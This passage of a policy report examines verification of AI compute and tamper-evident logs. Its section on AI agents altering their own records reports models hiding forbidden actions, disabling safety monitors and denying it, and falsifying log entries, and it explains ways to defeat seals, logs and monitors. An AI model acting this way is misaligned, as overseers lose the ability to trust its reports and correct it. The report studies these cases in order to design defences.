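Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures. This is a strong argument against relying on tamper-proofing but a weaker one against tamper evidence, because a state could break into an enclosure and still leave a mark. However, a laboratory that can get into an enclosure might also be able to repair it, and the seal tests described earlier show how easily inspectors can miss a good repair. Tamper evidence therefore requires at least some attacks to leave marks that inspectors can recognise.

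A state that wants to avoid getting caught needs every attack to stay hidden. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls such a party a covert adversary. (MIRI is a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.) Cheating doesn't pay for a covert adversary if

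chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, a detection chance above 10% would be enough to deter it. The verifier can reach this with several imperfect checks. For example, an attack with an independent 1% chance of being exposed on each server has a 63% chance of being exposed if it is used on 100 servers.

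Cankaya acknowledges that a state could practise in secret on copies of the verification equipment and use only attacks that had proved reliable. If practice cut the chance of exposure to 0.01% per server, the chance across 100 servers would be about 1%. Deterrence also fails against an owner who expects to gain so much that getting caught would not matter.

Deterrence also weakens if the owner can blame every mismatch on a fault, because getting caught then has few consequences. But a verifier that treats every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants both sides to learn in advance what typical false alarms look like, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

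### Guards and outside measurements

Physical attacks require access to the server, so guards and cameras outside the owner's control could remove much of the opportunity for them. Cankaya doubts that seals, hardware keys and chip fingerprints can fully protect equipment from a highly capable adversary in the near future. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. This would be expensive for one rented server but more reasonable for a site with 10,000 servers.

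Measurements of power and network use can also help, because an owner can't falsify them with an extracted key, and an undeclared server still uses electricity. But if the site's meter has a 1% error, an owner with 10,000 declared servers could hide about 100 more, so the meter would reveal only large omissions.

It is harder to tell from such measurements what a server is doing. Ansari cites software that, in cooperative settings, identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power, network traffic and processor use. Nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Ansari also notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The change to firmware C would probably not show up unless it made the server work harder or send different traffic.

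### MIRI's design without a shared chip

Rival states might not agree on any chip manufacturer, so Cankaya proposes a system in which they don't have to trust the same chip. Technicians could add it to existing servers, ideally for less than 1% of the hardware's cost. It records the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers:

1. A network tap, which is a small device on the servers' outside connection, copies the traffic and hashes it.
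2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the owner and the verifier receive the same ones. The owner keeps the traffic and recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. The owner brings the matching traffic into an isolated room at the data centre.
4. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one that the owner trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes and re-runs the AI computation that supposedly produced it.
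5. If all three agree, a short result leaves the room, and both sides receive identical copies.

The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple ones without digital logic, such as the glass fibre splitters. Each side also needs a small computer of its own that it trusts. This computer can send the heavy calculations to an ordinary accelerator without revealing the answer the owner claimed, so a compromised accelerator can't pass the check just by repeating that answer.

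This system wouldn't record firmware C, but it would be useful in August. If the owner secretly ran the fine-tuned model while declaring the old one, re-running the old model would often give different answers from those in the traffic. An owner who can't supply traffic that matches a hash fails the check outright. If the answers differ, or the three sets of computers disagree, an investigation follows, because a technical fault could cause either.

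If the verifier makes 3,000 random checks and finds no violation, it can be 95% confident that violations make up no more than about 0.1% of the total. In one of Cankaya's examples, 200,000 GPUs answer about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would still be about 17 million requests a day.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room. Cankaya cites a system that takes about 13 minutes on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is slow, but it may be fast enough for random checks.

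The design depends on someone installing the taps securely, which the draft doesn't explain how to do, and on the servers having no useful way to communicate around them. Cankaya expects that defences could limit hidden signals, such as radio or signals through the power cables, to less than a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, about 11 megabytes could leave in a day, which is tiny compared with a large model's weights but enough for several long books.

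Almost all outgoing traffic must also be reproducible, and the draft leaves open how practical this would be in a working data centre. Finally, Cankaya would have each side treat any chip it didn't make domestically as untrusted. Many countries can't make suitable chips, so they would have to rely on an ally's.

### The "Six Layers" scheme

Baker and colleagues take a broader approach. They combine technical checks with information from people, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

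| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed traces of what the chips did | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips, for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, for comparison with declared work | Checking the declared work probably requires separate trusted computers |
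| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | Some people may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Information from human sources and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily verify it |

Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself if states implement it fully, so the owner would have to defeat all six to hide a violation. Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of missing a violation. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is about 0.07%. If the three technical layers always fail together, for example because the same dishonest guards protect all the equipment, the chance rises to about 0.8%.

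The other three layers don't depend on the hardware, so an extracted key wouldn't defeat them. The technician who replaced the board in June, for example, might tell an inspector about a second visit that the owner never logged. These layers also need little new technology, so states could set them up sooner.

Baker and colleagues think owners will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their scheme also covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Running firmware C on eight accelerators for four days would fall far below this threshold.

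### Dishonest manufacturers and verifiers

A dishonest manufacturer could do more damage than a single owner. It could keep copies of the keys it puts into chips, issue certificates for chips that don't exist, or publish reference values for firmware with a hidden function. The March inspection might then find nothing wrong. Ansari considers states a more serious threat when they backdoor a whole production run than when they attack individual chips.

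An open design like Caliptra's lets outsiders look for flaws, but a buyer can't easily confirm that the finished chip matches the design. Cankaya cites research on hidden changes to a chip that add no circuits and are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

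Using parts from several manufacturers would make a conspiracy harder. If one company made the server's TPM and another made its accelerators, both might have to help the owner hide the July change. Manufacturers could also publish their device certificates in a transparency log. Outsiders could then notice two certificates for the same serial number, although they couldn't detect a copied key from the log.

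A dishonest verifier could help the owner by ignoring a bad report. The regulator can guard against this by keeping the raw reports and occasionally asking another laboratory to check them. The same reports would protect an honest owner from a false accusation, because an independent laboratory could repeat the check.

A hostile verifier might also try to steal the model. In Cankaya's design, the owner sees everything the verifier's equipment sends and can change the timing of the messages to remove any hidden signal. The verifier's computer could still be set up to leak one bit with each false error it reports, so both sides would have to agree in advance on how many errors to tolerate.

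## What if the AI system alters its own records?

An honest owner can also end up with a false history if an AI agent runs the server. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as a command line, largely without human help. Suppose the owner gives an agent administrator rights on 5 July and asks it to fix slow responses. The agent loads firmware C on 6 July and restores firmware B on 10 July. The agent also writes the server's log, and nobody at the company has heard of firmware C.

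In some ways an agent is easier to catch than a dishonest owner. It can change almost any software on the host, but it can't open the case, so it would have to persuade a technician to help with the physical attacks described earlier. The owner also wants an accurate log, and can send copies to a machine that the agent can't log in to. However, an agent can act at any hour, and might make a change, reverse it and edit the log within seconds.

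### Permission and accuracy

Whether the agent had permission and whether it reported the change accurately are separate matters.

| | Accurate entry | False entry |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approved firmware C | "Loaded C for the approved test" | "Tested C on one accelerator first", when the agent went straight to all eight |
| Nobody approved firmware C | "Loaded C to fix slow responses, without approval" | "Firmware B throughout", or an invented approval |

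The owner can undo an unapproved change and restrict the agent's rights if the agent's entry about it is accurate, but not if the entry is false. Even a false entry about an approved change is harmful, because the owner then has to doubt the agent's other entries.

A false entry doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive. The agent may have made a mistake, or an outsider may have hidden instructions in text that it read. *AI Identity* points out that an agent's credentials stay valid when an outsider hijacks it this way, so the log would show an ordinary action by the usual agent. The log might also fail to identify the agent. *AI Identity* cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave their agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If the agent used a technician's account, the July entry would name the technician.

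Sokolov judges permission separately from the state of the machine. An action is authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the platform is attested, contested or expired, which gives nine possible verdicts. If firmware C is a genuine NVIDIA release, the July change is "unauthorised, attested". The hardware check passes, so only the missing permission reveals a problem. Sokolov's experiment didn't test this verdict because it treated every action as authorised. The permission result depends only on the action record and the policy, so an agent that writes its own record could invent an approval unless the approver has to sign it with a key the agent can't use.

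### What developers have reported

AI developers have published cases in which models misreported or hid what they had done. None of the cases below involved accelerator firmware, but they are relevant to how far an owner can rely on an agent's own account of its actions.

*GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on two system cards (documents in which developers describe a model and its tests), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex deleted alerts about its own activity during one simulated cyberattack before the model's release. The exercise tested whether the model could evade detection, so it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary work.

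Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview took forbidden actions and then tried to conceal them in under 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card. At just under that rate, 10 million interactions would include nearly 100 such cases. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the final version seems to behave better, and that Anthropic thinks the model was probably trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. That is reassuring about the model's aims, but an agent's falsified records would be inaccurate whether it was hiding a shortcut or a secret plan.

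OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes two that involve false or hidden records. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions telling its later runs how to hide mistakes. This happened in many instances, though the rate is not stated. In a single incident during testing, another model invented financial figures and presented them as from a legitimate source.

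A month later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened misbehaviour monitors during ordinary internal coding work on 3 and 6 October, and that one of them denied it when asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software without monitoring, again without saying how often. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company doesn't yet know whether the models followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

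Newer models may do this less often. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But October's false denial also came from Astra, so an owner can't rely on a low average rate to show that a particular log is accurate.

All these figures come from the developers, and they count only what someone noticed. They can't include an agent that hid a change successfully.

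Anyone who designs a log for an AI agent should expect the agent to take the log into account. Help Net Security reports that in both October cases, the agent's reasoning addressed whether the monitor should stay on. The cases also undermine Hicks's 2023 assumption that a computer, unlike a person who may behave differently when watched, can't be aware that its actions are being logged.

### A new key for every entry

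If an agent does tamper with its log, the owner will want at least the earlier entries to survive. Forward security, which Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined for audit logs in 1997, provides this. Schneier and Kelsey based their 1999 method on the same idea.

The method uses message authentication codes, which are short tags computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the same key can recompute a tag to check it. Before the log starts, the logging program and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a first key, K₁. For each entry, the program does the following:

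1. It adds the entry to a hash chain and uses the current key to compute a tag for the newest hash.
2. It hashes the current key to get the next one: next key = H(current key).
3. It erases the current key.

Computing the next key is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from a key to the one before it. Suppose the log has four entries in July, and the agent takes over the logging program after the second.

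| Entry | Event | Key | Available to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 July, monthly quote shows firmware B | K₁ | No, the program has erased it |
| 2 | 5 July, agent receives administrator rights | K₂ = H(K₁) | No, the program has erased it |
| 3 | 6 July, firmware B to C | K₃ = H(K₂) | Yes, it is in memory at the takeover |
| 4 | 10 July, firmware C to B | K₄ = H(K₃) | Yes, the agent can compute it from K₃ |

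If the agent rewrites entry 2 to hide its new rights, it needs a new tag made with K₂, which it can't compute. The trusted machine still has K₁, so it can derive K₂, recompute the tag and find the mismatch. Entry 1 has the same protection.

The agent can write anything in entries 3 and 4. It could replace the firmware change with "6 July: routine check, firmware B" and give this entry a valid tag with K₃. No cryptographic method prevents this. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* states that after a takeover, the machine will write whatever the attacker wants.

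The first two entries are protected only if the program erases the old keys, including any copies in backups, and the verifier checks every tag. If the agent takes over after the program has written entry 2 but before it has erased K₂, entry 2 is unprotected too. Suppose instead that K₂ has been erased, and the agent changes entry 2, recomputes the hash chain from there and makes new tags for entries 3 and 4. The last tag is valid, so a verifier who checked only that tag would accept the altered log. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, identify this weakness in Schneier and Kelsey's procedure for checking a log that is still on the machine. The trusted machine detects the change only when it receives the whole log and checks each tag.

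Anyone who can check these tags can also forge them, because both jobs use the same key. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography instead, so a regulator could check entries without being able to write them.

Forward security is little help if the agent has administrator rights from the first day, as with an owner who is dishonest from the start. The log also doesn't show when the agent first read a key, so in the example the verifier should treat everything after 5 July as suspect unless other evidence confirms it.

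### Cutting off the end

Instead of rewriting entry 2, the agent could delete it and everything after it. Entry 1 still has a valid tag, so the shortened log passes every check. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and show that the Bellare-Yee and Schneier-Kelsey schemes are both vulnerable to it.

The agent doesn't have K₂, so it can't write a new second entry, and the log has to stop on 1 July. A verifier who doesn't know how many entries to expect can't distinguish this from a month with nothing to record.

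The simplest fix is for the trusted machine to keep its own count of the log's entries. If its count on 5 July was two, it would reject a log with one. The daily entries suggested earlier would help too. An agent that cut the log back to 1 July couldn't then produce a valid entry for 2 July, and the gap would reveal the deletion. Ma and Tsudik object that a fixed schedule wastes computing power and storage in logs where events arrive irregularly. That is a fair objection for a busy activity log, but a daily entry would take little computing power or storage in a configuration log that gets a few entries a month.

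In Ma and Tsudik's own solution, the program folds each new tag into a single running tag and erases the separate ones. After entry 2, the running tag covers entries 1 and 2. To delete entry 2, the agent would need the running tag from after entry 1, which no longer exists unless a backup contains a copy. The agent could still drop entries 3 and 4 if it saved the running tag at the takeover, but those entries were already unreliable.

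In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the program also writes a closing entry and then erases the last key. If the program closed its log every night and opened a new one with a fresh key, an agent that took over on Tuesday couldn't shorten Monday's log without removing the closing entry.

All of these methods detect deletion only once the log reaches someone outside, and none of them prevents it. Schneier and Kelsey note that prevention requires a medium the machine can't erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

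### Putting the record out of the agent's reach

An accurate account of 6 to 10 July therefore has to come from something the agent doesn't control. Ordinary agent logs don't meet this requirement. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. Operating systems can mark a file as append-only, but an agent with administrator rights can usually remove the mark. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems.

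The measurements should come from a layer below the software that the agent can change. If the agent logged "firmware B throughout", a restart count in the TPM or a journey measurement in the accelerator could contradict that entry. The agent could still lie about its reasons, because the hardware doesn't measure them.

The server should also send out its entries quickly. Schneier and Kelsey suggest matching the sending rate to the expected rate of takeovers, so a machine that someone might take over once a minute should send its entries at least once or twice a minute. They add that with a fast, reliable connection it is better to send each entry immediately. A server in a data centre normally has such a connection, so forward security would mainly protect entries that pile up during a network failure. For firmware, the earlier rule, "record first, then load the firmware", would keep an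 agent from changing the firmware first and then blocking the entry that reports the change.

Sending entries quickly doesn't help if nobody sees them. In the 3 October case, the monitor kept recording its findings, but the alerts no longer reached anyone. The outside machine should therefore raise its own alarm when expected messages stop.

Keeping the signing key in a TPM stops the agent from copying it, but an administrator might ask the TPM to sign a false entry. A separate component that takes no instructions from the agent should compose the entries from the measurements and request the signatures. The agent can sign its explanations with a different key, so readers know whose account they are reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Such a log could help an investigator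 understand why the agent loaded firmware C, but it is still the agent's account. These logs may also contain personal data and access credentials, which is another reason to keep them away from the agent.

Finally, someone else should approve the change. The approver could sign the hash of firmware C, the accelerator's identity and an expiry date, and the accelerator could refuse to load C without that signature. *AI Identity* describes similar checkpoints for software tools. Each checkpoint compares an action with a policy and blocks the action before it runs if the policy forbids it. The paper also finds that no protocol in use can prove which person authorised an action after one agent has passed the task to a second agent, and the second has passed it to a third. The approval should therefore go directly from the approver to the accelerator.

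A second AI agent may be a poor approver. In both October cases, a subagent took part in the change. OpenAI already required an automated reviewer for its internal coding agents and expected it to block attempts to bypass security measures, but nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring. It also plans to require a documented safety argument for the monitoring of each type of workload, and to shut down workloads that don't meet this requirement.

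The same problem arises when servers are used to verify each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines copy each other's latest hashes into their own logs, so that an attacker would have to alter several logs at once. But those logs aren't independent if copies of one agent run all 10,000 of a company's servers. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so owners can't assume that agents will only misbehave one at a time. Some of the hashes should therefore go to outside witnesses, as described earlier.

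### Who wrote the logging software?

Even a logger on a separate machine may depend on the agent's model if that model wrote the logger. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the code or how much of it was logging software. If it becomes common for models to write most of a company's code, the same model might run a server and write both the program that records changes to the server and the program that checks the record.

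A shared mistake seems a more likely problem. The model might misread a specification and write a logger that ignores firmware changes made without a restart. If it misreads the specification the same way when it writes the verifier's program, that program won't check for those changes either. Both programs will miss firmware C, so their results will match. Tests written by the same model could repeat the error.

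An AI system could also introduce a flaw deliberately. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview examines whether the model could put backdoors into code to help future misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The report lists this as one of six pathways to serious harm.

Owners can deal with this without banning AI-written code. The part that most needs to be independent only has to take measurements, tag entries and send them, so it is small enough for people to read line by line. They couldn't realistically do that for all the code a large company merges in a month. Another team could write the verifier's program, either by hand or with a different developer's model.

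The configuration history should also include the logging program. Measured boot should cover the program, and an outsider should approve its reference value. When the owner proposes a new version, the outsider should read the changed lines and not rely on a summary from the model that wrote them.

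## Who requires such records now, and who objects?

Nvidia already collects configuration data from AI chips in its customers' data centres through Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software it announced in December 2025 as an optional service. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to run the software, so that American officials can check where exported chips are. A bill in Congress would legally require location checks, and European and United Nations rules already require record-keeping for some AI systems, machines and vehicles.

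### What Fleet Intelligence collects and signs

An operator installs a small program, an agent, on each server. It sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, including power use, temperature, memory errors and how busy each GPU is. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia is releasing the agent's source code so that operators can see what it sends. According to *Inventory*, a page of Nvidia's user guide, the operator's dashboard also shows the versions of the GPU driver, the kernel, the operating system and CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs.

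The agent also obtains signed measurements from the GPUs, using the attestation described earlier. An Nvidia service compares them with reference values every day, or on request, and returns a pass or fail. This works only on Blackwell GPUs and their successors, Vera Rubin. The example server's H100s belong to the older Hopper generation, so Fleet Intelligence would monitor them but not check their firmware. If the server had Blackwell GPUs, the four events would probably look like this.

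| Event | What Fleet Intelligence would show |
|---|---|
| April, firmware A to B | A pass before and after, and a new driver version if the firmware came with a driver |
| June, new board in slot 5 | A different GPU in the inventory |
| July, firmware C for four days | A pass every day if C is a genuine Nvidia release, or a fail if it isn't |
| August, model fine-tuned | Nothing |

The July result depends on what C is because, as with the H100 check, a pass doesn't say which approved version the GPU ran.

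An owner can give outsiders an Nvidia-signed copy of the inventory. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that the signature covers the whole table and the time the service generated it. Anyone can use a free tool to check that the table came from Nvidia and that nobody has edited it since.

The signed table can still be false. The software versions come from an agent on the owner's machine, and an owner with administrator rights could run an altered agent. The operator also types in the "compute zone", a label that groups servers by place, when enrolling a server. A validly signed report could therefore label a server "Malaysia" when it is in another country.

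Nvidia doesn't publish the signatures in a public transparency log, and considers verification sound without one. Readers can detect edits to a report without a log, but they would have to compare copies to find out whether Nvidia had signed two different reports for the same server and date.

If someone steals the signing key, Nvidia replaces it and publishes only the new public key. The customer then downloads old reports again, and the service regenerates an identical table with a new signature. An inspector who had kept a hash of the March table could confirm that it hadn't changed, but only if the customer fetched the new copy and the service still had the data. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an older version of the manual, customers choose how long the service keeps their data, and the default is 365 days.

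### How signal delay limits a chip's location

A measured location is better evidence than a typed label. TRT World reports that Nvidia estimates a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the general method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is nearby:

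distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip after 4 milliseconds, with negligible processing time. The chip is at most 400 kilometres away, or 600 if the verifier cautiously assumes the speed of light in a vacuum. Southern China is more than 1,500 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there, but it could be in Singapore. Each landmark limits the chip to a circle around it, so adding a second landmark would narrow the location to where the two circles overlap.

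An owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Malaysia could therefore appear to be farther away, but a chip in China couldn't appear to be in Malaysia unless the owner had extracted its key and put it in a computer there.

Processing time is a practical problem because it adds to the measured delay. The combined attestation described earlier took 1.16 seconds, so the chip could be up to 116,000 kilometres away, farther than any place on Earth. The verifier has to time a much shorter exchange or subtract the least time that the chip could need for processing. If it subtracts too much, the chip looks closer than it is.

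GPS would be a poor substitute because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, Nvidia's location estimate is about as accurate as guessing from an internet address. That is usually enough to identify the country, which is what export officials mainly want to know, but not to show whether a server has moved between two buildings in the same city.

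### The November 2026 requirement

The new requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes a press release in which Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their products' identity and location in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, enforces export controls. Nvidia also plans to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

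CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that, according to Nvidia, the software reaches more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The imaginary company with 10,000 servers in the earlier examples would have 80,000 GPUs by itself, so this is a real deployment but not a large part of the world's AI hardware.

Nvidia had already made a similar demand on a smaller scale. Earlier in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia required cloud providers in the region to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

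It is unclear how strict the new rule will be. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when it starts, which generations of chip it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no enforcement procedures or penalties. The choice of generations matters because a rule that included Hopper GPUs would cover many chips whose firmware the service can't check.

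### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to a summary in The Standard.

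The mechanism doesn't have to be electronic. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips. A company attestation here is a sworn statement by people, not a signed report from a device, so a regulator who chose it would again be relying on the owner's word.

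The March text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to introduce the requirement, whereas the original bill allowed 180 days. It calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible when the Act becomes law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text mentions only "periodic" inspections, which might give owners time to move chips before each visit. Rehman has no legal training, but the concern is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it by requiring unannounced visits in its rules.

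In early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved including it in the final version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that this was the last approval needed and that negotiators had changed the text very little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

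The Act concerns where chips are, so an owner could comply fully without recording that it ran firmware C in July or fine-tuned the model in August.

### European and UN rules

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor the system and identify situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects its compliance or purpose. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 gives the organisation that uses the system the same duty.

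If the example server ranked job applicants, an owner who kept logs for exactly six months could delete the 1 March entries on the day of the September inspection. The logs might cover the August fine-tuning if it counted as a substantial modification, but Article 12 doesn't require an entry for a replaced board. The provider's technical documentation has to describe the hardware the system is meant to run on and the relevant firmware versions, but the provider writes it, and it describes the product in general rather than each server.

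The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, comes closer to requiring a configuration history. It applies to machines such as factory robots from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). Annex III requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information available at all times. The machine must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in that software, and of changes to its installed software or configuration. The same duty covers hardware components that give access to software critical for the machine's compliance.

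The machine must log interventions and each version of safety software uploaded after the sale, and keep this log for five years after the upload. If firmware C were safety software on a factory robot, the robot would have to keep a record of the July change until July five years later. A national authority can see the log if it gives reasons, but only to check that the machine complies with the regulation. Machines whose control systems change their own behaviour must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year.

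For vehicles, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to manage software updates in a way an approval authority can audit. The manufacturer can give each approved system, such as the brakes, a software identification number (RXSWIN). For each number, it must keep a register of the software versions before and after an update, with data for checking their integrity, and it must be able to identify the relevant hardware components. The number has to change only if an update affects the vehicle's approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may have different software.

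| Rule | Hardware changes | Software changes | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's requirement | Which GPUs are present, and where | Driver and system versions, plus a daily pass or fail on newer GPUs | Power, temperature, errors and workload |
| Chip Security Act (not yet law) | Location of exported chips | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | No | Only events relevant to a substantial modification | Yes, for at least six months |
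| Machinery Regulation | Interventions in some components | Yes, for five years | Safety decisions of some machines, for one year |
| UN Regulation 156 | Components of approved systems | Versions before and after an update | No |

None of these rules requires an outside party to hold hashes of the records. The Machinery Regulation requires protection against deliberate corruption, and Regulation 156 requires protection of the identification numbers on the vehicle. The AI Act's cybersecurity article is mainly about attacks by unauthorised outsiders. An owner who edited its own log would break the law but might leave no trace.

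### Is it feasible?

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the proposed tracking duties "burdensome" and asked for a full review of feasibility and standards first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Some critics of the bill added that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years.

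Supporters reply that location checks don't need a new chip. James Petrie, who worked on the sealed enclosures described earlier, cites Nvidia documentation showing that the company's processors already contain the necessary key. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimate that the firmware update could cost less than $1 million to roll out and take as little as six months. They expect the method to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signals from the chips were the cheapest of the bill's options.

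Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. The company's November decision to require the software is better evidence that it works, since requiring it would otherwise make little sense.

This answers the objection for finding which country a chip is in. But nobody has shown the method would withstand owners who open the case and extract keys, and a tamper-evident record of firmware and models would be a much larger project than a location check. The industry's request for standards is also reasonable, because inspectors will make more mistakes if they have to learn a different report format for every manufacturer.

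### Is it a back door?

In summer 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in its H20 chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports. They were concerned that such functions could give the United States access to secure Chinese systems.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's GPUs contain any of these, and argues that they never should. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip whose keys the government could obtain. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users didn't trust it. Nvidia distinguishes hidden hardware controls from open software that monitors a system "with the user's knowledge and consent".

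Using response delay to locate a chip doesn't require a backdoor or a kill switch, since the chip only has to answer a signed challenge. But the November decision weakens the part of Nvidia's defence that relies on customers' consent. If a neocloud must run Fleet Intelligence to stay on good terms with its main supplier, it hasn't freely chosen the software, even though it knows about it.

Foreign customers also can't fully verify the denial, because most of the GPU's firmware is closed, although they can read the agent's source code. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it goes online. That check could stop a smuggled chip from working, while the Chip Security Act could only reveal it. A customer who accepts tracking might reasonably fear that control will come next. A treaty or contract could reduce this fear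 by limiting the mechanism to reporting and letting the customer's own experts examine the firmware.

### Does the owner still control the machine?

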